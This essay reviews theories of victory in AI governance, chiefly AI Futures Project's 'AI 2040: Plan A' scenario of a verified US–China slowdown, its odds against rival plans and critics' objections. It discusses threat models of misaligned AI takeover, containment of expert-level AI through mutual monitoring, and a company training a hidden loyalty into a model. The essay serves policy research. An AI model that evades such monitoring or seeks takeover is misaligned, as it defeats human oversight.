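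The strategy has to be plausible, which excludes hoping that every major AI company will immediately and voluntarily stop. It also has to prescribe action, which excludes relying on luck, such as an unforeseen technical barrier. Finally, the theory as a whole should be robust, meaning that it works whether powerful AI arrives early or late, develops suddenly or gradually, and is easy or hard to make safe. A robust theory might be a set of conditional instructions, with one end state and strategy for a slow arrival and another for a fast one.

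Convergence Analysis discusses three candidates. The first is an indefinite *moratorium* on AI beyond some threshold. It is secure as long as it holds, and it keeps options open because people could lift it once they had reliable safeguards. Its main difficulty is a lack of motive, as in the worked example but on a larger scale. Governments and companies would have to give up both a possible strategic advantage and the peaceful benefits of more capable AI, and enforcing the moratorium would require unprecedented coordination. The precedents are mixed. Since the Cold War, states have largely limited the spread of nuclear weapons but have had less success giving up their own.

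A *single controlled enforcer*, which Convergence Analysis calls an "AI leviathan", would use advanced AI to stop anyone else from building it. The first developer might create the enforcer alone, or several developers might create it together. This route needs less consent than a moratorium, because the enforcer could compel those who refused. But someone has to build and control an extremely powerful AI system before it can protect anyone, and a mistake in its design might be permanent. Human control would make mistakes easier to correct, but would also give malicious or unwise people a way to misuse the enforcer. The proposal also doesn't settle who should build it or whose interests it should serve.

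Convergence Analysis argues that the enforcer is not worth attempting if the first powerful AI is more likely to pursue harmful goals than an ordinary moratorium is to succeed. This rule for choosing between the two routes seems wrong. Suppose the chance of harmful goals is 30% and a moratorium has a 20% chance of success. Under the rule, the enforcer is not worth attempting, although it would avoid that failure 70% of the time. A planner should compare the two routes' chances of success, and then allow for how bad each failure would be. A failed moratorium might still leave some chance of survival, and even a controlled enforcer might become a tyranny.

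*Defensive acceleration*, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, means developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones until defence has a lasting advantage. Governments could fund research on cybersecurity, protection against biological weapons and AI safety, and could prohibit some offensive technologies. This route requires fewer prohibitions than the others, and unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can help to defend against an attack as well as deter one. But companies develop what they can sell, and people cannot always tell in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders more. If the strategy also requires rivals to slow down offensive work, it faces the same motive problem as the moratorium. Convergence Analysis suggests that defensive acceleration might work better as a complement to another route.

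Despite these difficulties, it judged all three candidates plausible and did not choose between them. "Plausible" here excludes only the most obvious wishful thinking. Asking who would act at each step, and why, distinguishes the candidates more clearly.

One forum commenter objected to the whole approach, arguing that theories of victory in war come from studying what failed in past wars, and that AI planners have no such record. The closest precedent Convergence Analysis offers is the plans people made for nuclear weapons after 1945. Those plans include rival strategies to study, but they partly support the objection. Convergence Analysis concedes that the world has still not reached existential security from nuclear weapons, since deterrence works only if the nuclear powers behave rationally enough.

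This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that a whole theory of victory will work, but a weaker reason to stop making such theories. Without having seen anyone succeed, people can still learn whether inspectors can find a hidden training run, or how states have behaved under other arms agreements. They can also discard a theory that depends on an actor with no motive to do its part. But they cannot learn from these tests whether the remaining steps would together be enough.

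### Preparing for decisions instead of planning them

In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe predicted that any attempt to draft a blueprint for the international control of AI many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", because the right plan will depend on which governments are strong, what dangers people perceive, where outsiders can control the technology, and who is in office. He still thought the attempt worthwhile, because people who try to plan learn about the problem and can use that knowledge in situations they did not foresee.

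His alternative model has two stages. Research first produces assets, which later help someone make an important decision well. The decision-maker might be a chief executive, a general, a diplomat or an AI researcher. The assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also competent advisers, a shared perception of the risks, and the credibility and connections that get an expert a hearing. The research team doesn't need to know which decision will matter, only which assets would be useful across many possible decisions.

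Dafoe contrasted this with a "product model", in which the value of research lies in written answers to specific questions. That model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what the product should do. In AI governance, he estimated, perhaps 80% of the value comes from other sources, such as training researchers, bringing in people from different disciplines, and giving authority to those who think carefully about long-term risks. He gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as a claim that written answers provide the smaller part of the value. He added that producing good answers might still be the best way to achieve the rest, much as governments award science grants on the merit of the research but justify the spending partly by the expertise it creates.

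How broad the collection of assets should be depends on the expected danger. If one developer may soon build a superintelligence that improves itself rapidly, Dafoe thought it made sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. If the danger comes from many AI systems gradually changing war, work and politics, experts in all those fields might be useful. He was uncertain enough to want a diverse portfolio.

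His own later career fits the model, because joining Google DeepMind was a way to acquire an asset in his sense. He had been an informal adviser to two of its founders, and he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he joined because an adviser can do more from inside the company, with a better understanding of the decisions its leaders face and access to more of them.

The model does not require a full route, which also makes it hard to test. Almost any research project trains someone, and almost any conference creates connections, so a funder can always say that the asset will be useful one day. Assets can also do harm, as when an adviser with excellent access and a mistaken view of the danger makes a decision worse. The model also assumes that there is time to build assets before the decisions are made. That assumption was safer in 2020 than it is for someone who expects those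 decisions within two or three years. A partial remedy is to name at least one decision that each asset should improve, and roughly when that decision might be made. In the worked example, a team that had run the inspection trial would be an asset for any later negotiation about data centres, even if the method it tested failed.

### The search for intermediate goals

Funders need something between a full plan and general preparation. An intermediate goal is a nearer aim that people pursue because reaching it should make the long-term outcome more likely. If funders could agree on a set of these goals, they could pay specialists to pursue them, including specialists with no interest in the long-term future.

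Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grant-making at Open Philanthropy, explained in 2021 why this had been so difficult. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus on which ones would do more good than harm. They disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Until that question is settled, it is unclear whether a goal like slowing the leading companies would be good.

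He described two other obstacles that made this one worse. Few people had both his long-term concerns and the relevant skills; he guessed that there were only a few thousand committed longtermists. It was also hard to divide the strategic problem into projects that outsiders could usefully take on, because a researcher's approach to a question often depends on whether the long-term outcome is what they care about. His advice, which resembled Dafoe's, was that people should spend years building credibility and experience so that they would be in useful positions during a "crunch time" when the most important decisions are made. If that period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

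A commenter who had helped governments with long-term decisions disputed the claim that people had tried hard and failed. The commenter had seen almost none of the ordinary preparatory work, such as lists of possible goals, scenario exercises and comparisons of options, and people at several research organisations had said that nobody was doing it. The commenter also had not found such goals hard to identify. One was that people with influence over AI should be well equipped to make good decisions if a crunch time came. This goal led to specific proposals, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

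Muehlhauser replied that there had been a fair amount of such work in private, and that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already favour its conclusions. Even improving governments' understanding of AI policy had not won consensus, he said, though critics often objected that it would make little difference rather than that it would do harm. His reply does not refute the charge of neglect, because outsiders cannot read the private work to judge its quality. It does show a weakness in the commenter's example. Well-prepared decision-makers are an asset in Dafoe's sense, and few people would oppose having more of them, but the goal does not specify what they should do about the speed of AI progress.

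Open Philanthropy commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and received 107 responses (47%). The survey defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. By that standard, making hidden training runs detectable is an intermediate goal, and the trial at one data centre is an intervention.

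The respondents described their own theory of victory and said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. They could suggest further goals, and they estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive. The announcement does not report how the answers were distributed. Rethink Priorities offered a summary of the results to people who requested access and expected them to follow its sharing policy, so readers without access cannot tell from the survey which goals have broad support.

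Even a complete set of answers would be out of date by now. The respondents wrote before several of the laws and commitments listed in *Position*, including the European Union's AI Act, China's rules on generative AI and the voluntary commitments of the leading American companies, so some of the 53 goals may since have become easier, harder or irrelevant. A year after the survey, LawAI still found that the field lacked clarity about its different research programmes. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a later survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected expert opinion on the practices of companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence. Its subject is narrower, so its answers cannot update the earlier ones.

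A survey can also measure only the goals that people have already thought of, and approval of funding for a goal is not an estimate of whether it would work. One critic on a forum accepted that surveys help people learn what others believe, but argued that finding good goals takes different work: reasoning backward from the outcome, looking for the main barriers, inviting attacks on each idea, and collecting information about the available options. The worked example supports this in a small way. Most of those 107 people could probably have named inspection as a worthwhile goal, but it took following the chain down to level 2 to see that a better inspection method does not solve the harder problem of giving a government a reason to accept it.

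## One route written out in full: AI 2040 and its Plan A

Six authors at the AI Futures Project, an American research non-profit, have tried to work out what would give governments that reason. On 9 July 2026 they released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that runs year by year from 2027 to 2040. In it, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and hold back superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived around 2030, for a decade. In their announcement, *AI 2040*, they call the plan a recommendation and not a prediction, though they think it plausible enough to aim for.

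The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends badly. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy organisation, led the new project. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group, supplied many of the main ideas. The other authors are Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultancy's guide written with AI's help, follows the 90-page original closely and notes where the authors have since changed their numbers.

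AI 2040 recommends that governments carry out Plan A, and it predicts what would happen if they did. A reader can favour the plan's agreement with China and still reject the forecast that the American economy would then grow by half in a single year.

### Scenario scrutiny

Scenario scrutiny means testing a policy by writing a detailed, believable, year-by-year story in which it succeeds. The authors think most AI policy proposals fail this test, because writing down who does what and when shows that the policy is less likely to work, or would work more messily, than its supporters had admitted. Marsh made a similar complaint about proposals that look good only until someone traces their effects, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the same group.

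Writing the plan as a story changed the authors' plan. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. When they wrote that part, they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways of checking compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and gave this research a higher priority in the present.

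A planner working backward from the pact could have found the same precondition. But writing forward adds dates, which can show that a necessary technology will arrive too late for the decision that depends on it. Writing forward also makes the planner ask questions about the people involved, such as what happens if the head of the leading company secretly wants to be a dictator.

However, the planner also decides how everyone in the story responds. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the scenario assumes American leaders make good decisions, while everyone else has to behave as they plausibly would, which includes cheating when it benefits them. This tests the foreign part of the plan much harder than the domestic part. Detail can also mislead readers, because adding steps often makes a story more convincing even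 though each one makes the whole sequence less likely.

### The links in order

| Link | Who acts | Why they would | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political will, 2027–29 | American voters and a president | Fear of job losses and of AI that nobody controls | Trends in AI progress; the good decision itself is an assumption |
| US–China agreement, 2029 | The two governments | Each fears the race, and China is losing it | An argument from each side's interests |
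| Verification, from 2029 | Inspectors, chip makers and data-centre owners | Each government wants to catch the other cheating | The small number of chip factories, and a model of secret projects |
| Slower, open research, from 2030 | AI companies under national regulators | The law requires it, and secret discoveries no longer pay | Economic reasoning and a model of AI progress |
| Deterrence, by 2034 | The two governments | Whoever breaks the deal loses its newest computers | An analogy with nuclear deterrence |
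| Pause at expert level, 2035 | The countries in the agreement | They need time to learn whether they can trust AI | A judgement that people can still contain AI at this level |
| Superintelligence, 2040 | Regulators, helped by AI | Trustworthy AI could end the risk that the deal breaks down | A forecast of how fast safety research would go |

In the scenario, Congress first responds by passing an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which does little to change the race. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. Several alarming advances convince the government that it is losing control of events, but its analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the US slowed down alone. In 2029 the president declares that the race must end and proposes international cooperation.

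Kokotajlo defends the dates behind this story in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. He bases this on the growing length of the programming tasks that AI can complete alone and the growing revenue of AI companies. These trends are evidence about when AI might become alarming, but not much evidence about whether voters and a president would respond by seeking a deal with China.

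China accepts the deal because its leaders worry about unemployment, social disruption and AI that escapes control, and fear what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. But the scenario's deal gives the United States 35% of the world's AI computing power and robots and China only 20%, with the other 45% going to all other countries. China's leaders would have to prefer a guaranteed second place to a race they might lose, which is plausible if they believe they are losing and much less so if they expect to catch up.

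### Checking without trust

The first checks are crude. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that AI 2040 uses as a unit of computing power) have to declare them. Their suppliers, including the chip factories, declare their sales, and analysts from many countries study the declarations. Within a year the governments have accounted for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power. They cannot trace about 1% of sales, mainly because of smuggling and discarded chips. Satellite images reveal half of what is missing, and both governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

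Meanwhile all new training stops, although companies can keep running existing models for customers. Each side fits devices to the other's data centres to confirm that nobody is training anything new. By the end of the year most other countries have joined, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

This link has the strongest evidence of any in the plan. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines they need. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo argues that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Alexander says investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario's main text, each government ends the year confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

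The weak point is timing. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to need another one or two years of work, but in the scenario the governments install it in the same year they make the deal, so somebody has to start well before the president takes an interest. This is one of the few steps that engineers could begin now without waiting for a politician.

### Four principles for the 2030s

In 2030 research restarts under four principles, the first of which is to buy time. Governments forbid the rapid feedback loop in which AI automates AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one year.

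The second principle is total research transparency. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. Rivals and outside auditors could then spot dangerous practices, or a hidden loyalty a company had trained into its AI. The third principle, wide diffusion, follows from the other two. If progress is slow and the methods are public, dozens of companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders. AI 2040 argues for this because a few chief executives, or one president, might otherwise control AI systems powerful enough to take over a state.

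The fourth principle, reversibility, deals with a problem that the first three create. The world keeps building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal later collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power and be more dangerous than before. The Consortium therefore tries to get most of its progress from bigger data centres rather than better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once others know it.

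The two powers also build their new data centres where the rival can destroy them, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If China broke the agreement, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy the computers to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. Each country would lose the hardware it had gained under the deal, and ideally nobody would die. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

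### The pause and the handover

By 2035 AI matches or surpasses the best human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. AI 2040 argues that people can still contain AI at this level by having different systems watch one another and teams of testers look for weaknesses, even if nobody is sure that the systems have acceptable goals. It does not expect containment to work for superintelligence.

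The Consortium then puts vast numbers of these expert-level systems to work on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could solve the problem in a few years. But these AIs would have to be honest already, so in the scenario people use whatever work they can safely get from imperfect systems to build slightly more trustworthy ones, and repeat the process.

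In 2040 regulators relax the limits, and people hand over so many institutions to AI that they could no longer shut it down. In Alexander's account, AI gets the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making ordinary policy. The move to superintelligence then resumes. In Convergence Analysis's terms, the plan starts as a partial moratorium and ends with something like an enforcer, though many countries build this one in public view.

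The plan allows the pause to last until alignment is solved, but there are reasons to hurry. Alexander notes that the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. He also reports the group's calculation that if China hid 1.5% of its computing power and used it for a secret project, it would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. And as chips and algorithms improve, someone may eventually be able to build dangerous AI with equipment that inspectors cannot find. If alignment takes 30 years, the Consortium's agreement may end before the problem is solved.

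### What the authors' odds refer to

The scenario also describes other ways for the United States to respond in 2029. In Plan B it sabotages China's AI programme to lengthen its own lead. In Plan C the leading American company spends part of its lead on safety, and a variant, C+, adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety. Plan S is an indefinite halt. A supplement by Lifland compares them, and Hamamoto reports these figures from it:

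| Plan | From automated programming to AI able to take over | Avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | A great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B, sabotage | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, one company slows | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
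| D, race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The three middle columns give Lifland's medians, assuming that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the six authors, without that assumption. The 42% is therefore Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the world tries Plan A. Hamamoto's first version wrongly presented it as the authors' estimate of the chance that Plan A will succeed. Lifland wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but confident that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B, C and D. He gave no comparable figures for Plan S.

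80,000 Hours gives a higher chance of adoption, 5–20%, but for a broader event, "Plan A (or something like it)". The 3–15% range is for Plan A as the supplement defines it, so the two estimates need not conflict.

In the interview, Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if Plan A happens. The supplement's estimates of the risk are higher. Individual authors there give a 70–81% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover under Plan A, which leaves a 19–30% chance of one. The most likely explanation is that Kokotajlo's figure assumes the plan happens, while the supplement's may include cases where a government attempts it and the deal collapses. Kokotajlo also may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe.

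An earlier estimate from a member of the team is even lower. Greenblatt (2025) described five plans, A to E, ranging from strong international cooperation to almost no effort on safety, and estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his Plan A and 75% under his Plan E. His Plan A included ten years of slow, controlled development, so the 7% estimate leaves out much of the risk that those ten years never happen.

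The authors agree more about Plan A than about the race. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt), so the benefit of switching to Plan A depends heavily on whose estimate is right. All five think Plan D is the most likely course.

### The missing politics

A forum essay also called *AI 2040*, subtitled "Is it Actually a Deal?", distinguishes the objection that the plan might fail to achieve what its authors want from the objection that attempting it might destroy things the critic values. Most of the published criticism is of the first kind, and much of it concerns the president's decision in 2029.

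A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement argued that the scenario tacitly assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI much as AI safety researchers do. In particular, they will have to see it as inseparable from relations with China, whereas politicians usually treat the two separately. The reader also asked why the government does not simply take over the AI companies. It has legal powers that might allow this, and many voters dislike the companies, so a candidate who promised a takeover could win more support than one who promised a complicated treaty.

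Kokotajlo conceded to Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". That assumption is reasonable in advice to a government, because an adviser does not have to explain why the client will take the advice. But a theory of change for anyone else omits the most important step if it doesn't explain how to get the government to act. In Maas's terms, the plan identifies a key actor with powerful levers but includes little about the pathway by which outsiders could reach that actor.

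The best available defence of Plan A is in Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready at that point shapes what follows. On this account, Plan A doesn't require persuading a president now. It depends on an alarming event, and on officials knowing about the document and using it when that event comes. This theory of change is more modest than the scenario's own story, and closer to Dafoe's idea of preparing assets for decisions that nobody can schedule. But a crisis also helps people with rival plans, including simpler ones such as a takeover of the companies.

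### Whether the pact would hold

Other critics accept the agreement but doubt that it would last. In a forum thread about AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant argued that limits on data centres would not be enough, because if researchers keep publishing freely, someone will probably discover a way to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Nobody could then enforce anything. The participant wanted legal limits on sharing new discoveries, with China and the United States each permanently stationing officials in the other's laboratories.

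Someone on the authors' side replied that such limits would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew about an efficient method, each could use it in secret without the other detecting it, so the deal would be least stable when it mattered most. The authors have also tried to reduce the danger by making discovery less profitable, since a company that has to publish its methods cannot keep the advantage. But there would still be some reward for being first, and much important past AI research came from people who gave their results away.

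Transparency also helps cheats, because a secret project could read everyone else's methods, though it would have little computing power. One forum reader asked why such a project would then need more than a decade to do what the scenario's open race does in about a year. The answer is based on AI 2040's model of how strongly progress depends on computing power, but AI 2040 lists secret projects as a very uncertain area where further research would help.

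The deterrent, destroying the new data centres, is meant to return both countries to where they stood before the deal, but one of them may prefer that position. Under the scenario's shares, the United States would lose more new hardware than China, so if by the 2030s the Chinese government felt cheated, the threat might not frighten it much.

### Who decides, and how much to settle now

Somebody has to interpret the evidence from inspections, because an unexplained gap in a company's chip records could be an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project. According to 80,000 Hours, each country in the scenario regulates its own companies and everyone else can check what they are doing, so there is no single global regulator. A forum commenter imagined how this could go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that make its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient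 Indian regulator approves it. Academics then suspect that the model has also become more intelligent, although it scores no better on the usual tests. They complain to the American regulator that the paper is too vague for them to reconstruct what the company did. It is unclear what the American regulator should do next, short of threatening to end the deal.

AI 2040 relies on publicity here, since rivals and auditors could see the research and raise the alarm. That would help people notice a possible violation but would not settle whether it was one. AI 2040 also admits that Plan S is simpler, and so harder for well-meaning but inexpert regulators to get wrong. It still prefers Plan A, on the grounds that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", with less safety research done in the meantime. This is a close judgement, and in the AI Futures Project thread the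 authors' side said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

The opposite complaint is that the plan decides too much in advance. An American commentator quoted by Hamamoto called everything after 2028 "completely guesswork". Dafoe's warning about blueprints for the international control of AI also applies. The authors partly agree. They open the scenario with Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and they have asked for stories about rival plans and different assumptions.

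Plan A's details are provisional, including its economic figures. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that any realistic scenario has an economy growing 50% in one year, and noted that the same growth spread over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. AI 2040 calls its economic model uncertain. In the version published at launch, the state paid every American adult about $25,000 a year starting in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035. By October, the text had payments starting at $45,000 in 2032 and reaching about $1 million. These figures matter little to the case for inspecting data centres, but some voters might support the plan because of the payments.

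Some commitments would be harder to revise than a forecast. Once companies have published their research, nobody can make it secret again, so total transparency is in tension with AI 2040's fourth principle. A cautious government might first give inspectors private access and decide about publication later.

### From publication to law

The AI 2040 team page describes the scenario as a recommendation to American policymakers, and Alexander says the team moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text for fear of putting off readers in Washington. He also hoped that ordinary voters would use the plan as a minimum standard and ask any politician with an AI proposal whether it would lead to an outcome at least as good.

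In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo asked engineers to develop verification devices. He asked people in policy to pursue smaller measures, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, hiring AI experts into government, and limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on research. These requests are much closer to a usable theory of change than the president's speech in 2029, because each one has an actor who could start now.

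Within a month, AI Futures Project also reconsidered the order of the steps. *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August, says it may be better to regulate American companies first and then extend the rules abroad. In the scenario, fear of China prevents this. The paper argues that slowing the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. If Chinese companies depend less on American research than the paper assumes, fear of China is again a reason not to regulate American companies first.

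They offered four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The second requires companies to use, say, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. The third would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last sets a maximum level of risk, and independent assessors would estimate each company's risk.

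To illustrate the last option, AI 2040 gives a hypothetical case in which racing through the final stages carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, the 40% risk averages about 1% a month for each. AI 2040 acknowledges how bad this is. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Even if domestic regulation worked as hoped, the danger would be far greater than AI 2040 predicts under Plan A, so the paper calls for regulation to lead to an international agreement as early as possible.

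Others were pursuing similar aims that summer. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported plans for an hour-long, bipartisan briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, none of whom is an author of the scenario. A one-page summary for policymakers appeared on the scenario's site on 9 September.

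Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, which was the clearest official step involving the authors. He asked for much more transparency from the AI industry. He also cited estimates that the leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and argued that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly. The hearing is evidence of some interest in Congress, but Hamamoto's chronology, which runs to early October 2026, lists no bill based on the plan.

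American law on advanced AI has been changing anyway. ARI (2026), a review by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of new models on unspecified criteria. Three states had passed laws on companies' safety frameworks, the leading developers had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and Congress was considering many measures. ARI attributed the growing pressure for regulation to the speed of AI progress over the previous two years, most of which came before Plan A. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported that the federal government had actively opposed state regulation of the most capable models.

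Congress could pass Kokotajlo's 10% limit without any agreement with China. The pact requires a president to propose it and China's leaders to accept it, and even in AI 2040 neither happens before 2029.

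## Choosing actions that serve several routes

Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend Plan A but think it unlikely to happen, so someone who works only on Plan A will probably be preparing for a pact that nobody signs. That may still be worthwhile if the pact would make a large enough difference. The alternative is to choose robust actions, which do reasonably well on most of the routes governments might take.

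Some organisations commit to one route. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's, because AI will soon be powerful enough to help such governments repress their citizens on a new scale, and even to change the balance of power between countries. An official who accepts this argument can judge many policies by whether they lengthen the American lead. The judgement is harder if the official also wants to keep Plan A possible, because policies that lengthen the lead may also convince China's leaders that the United States means to win.

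### Three actions, three routes

A planner can compare actions in four steps:

1. List the routes that governments might take, and the scenarios, such as fast or slow AI progress, that the planner cannot control.
2. Score each action for each combination of route and scenario.
3. Look for actions that do no harm in any of them.
4. Compare those actions with the best action for each route, to see what the planner loses by not committing.

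The table below is an invented example that covers a single scenario. The American government could try to keep a lead over China, regulate its own companies without a foreign agreement, or seek a pact with China. The percentages are the planner's guesses at how likely it is to take each route, and scores run from −10 to 10.

| Action | American lead (40%) | Domestic rules (30%) | Pact with China (30%) | Weighted average | Worst case |
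|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten export controls on chips | 8 | 1 | −6 | 1.7 | −6 |
| Develop inspection methods | −1 | 5 | 9 | 3.8 | −1 |
| Secure AI companies against theft | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2 |

Tighter export controls slow Chinese AI companies, which helps if the United States is trying to stay ahead but hurts if it is trying to win China's trust. Inspection methods are essential to the pact and useful to domestic regulators, but they slightly weaken the American lead because they strengthen other countries' demands to see inside American data centres. Better security helps on every route, though it matters a little less under a pact like Plan A's, in which companies publish most of their methods anyway.

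Export controls score highest on the most likely route, inspection has the highest average score, and security has the best worst case. Security is also the only action that does no harm on any route. Export controls are the hardest choice to defend here, because the planner sees a 60% chance that the government will take another route. The worst case deserves the most weight when a mistake would be permanent. The average makes more sense for a planner who trusts the scores and can tolerate some failures.

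Security scores 1.1 points lower than inspection on average, and 7 points lower if the government does seek a pact. The ranking also depends on the guesses. If the chance of the American lead rises above about 51%, and the other two routes stay equally likely, export controls have the best average. Security never has the best average, whatever the chance of the American lead.

The planner could also split the budget equally between inspection and security. If half the money has half the effect, this split scores 1, 4 and 5.5 on the three routes. It does no harm on any route, and its average of 3.25 is higher than security's.

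### What nine strategic visions have in common

Delaney and colleagues made a larger comparison of this kind, describing nine strategic visions. The visions differ in how and how much governments get involved, how centralised AI development becomes, and how countries deal with one another over powerful AI. These features can vary separately. For example, a race for an American lead and a pact with China might require equally active governments but very different relations between them.

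They rated each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: misaligned AI taking over, war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power. Rating the dangers separately is useful because a vision may reduce one and increase another. For example, a single national project might be careful with its AI and still give one president control over everyone else.

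The ratings appear as colours, with green for high feasibility or low risk, red for the opposite, and yellow in between. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. They reflect the opinions of four researchers, not how often such plans succeed. Colours are also hard to combine. If one vision is red for feasibility and green for all three dangers, and another is yellow throughout, readers have to decide how much feasibility they would give up for more safety.

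The report's conclusions about policy aims depend less on these ratings. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all the visions, probably because a thief who copies a model can destroy a country's lead, evade a regulator or cheat on a treaty. Someone who disagrees with every rating could still accept that. But the value of a wider American lead over China varies from vision to vision. A funder would therefore have to take a side in the argument about China before paying to widen the lead, but not before paying for security research.

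### Testing policies against possible futures

While Delaney and colleagues compared aims across plans that people might choose, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, compared policies across five futures that Europe might face. In Plateau, AI progress slows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete for strategic advantage. In Diplomacy, an AI incident or strong evidence of danger leads to international coordination. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own improvement.

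CFG's *AI Preparedness* began with more than forty possible policies. Evaluators scored each one for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the five futures. They also rated their confidence in recommending each policy and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to the evaluators' confidence and favourites. If three or more evaluators saw significant risks in particular futures, CFG flagged the policy as potentially controversial.

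The flag is a sensible safeguard, but a policy would not get one if only two evaluators thought it dangerous, and those two might be right. Because of the votes, a policy's place on the list partly reflects how much the evaluators liked it.

One of the twenty policies is a unified European capital market, which would let investors fund AI companies across the European Union without dealing with 27 sets of national rules. CFG considers it critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where money largely determines who can compete. It would be essential in Takeoff, because Europe would have to mobilise quickly, and important in Diplomacy, because Europe would have more to offer in negotiations. It would be valuable but less urgent in Plateau. However, CFG rates the policy's political tractability as low and its difficulty as high, so Europe might not adopt it in any of the five futures, even though it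 might help in all of them.

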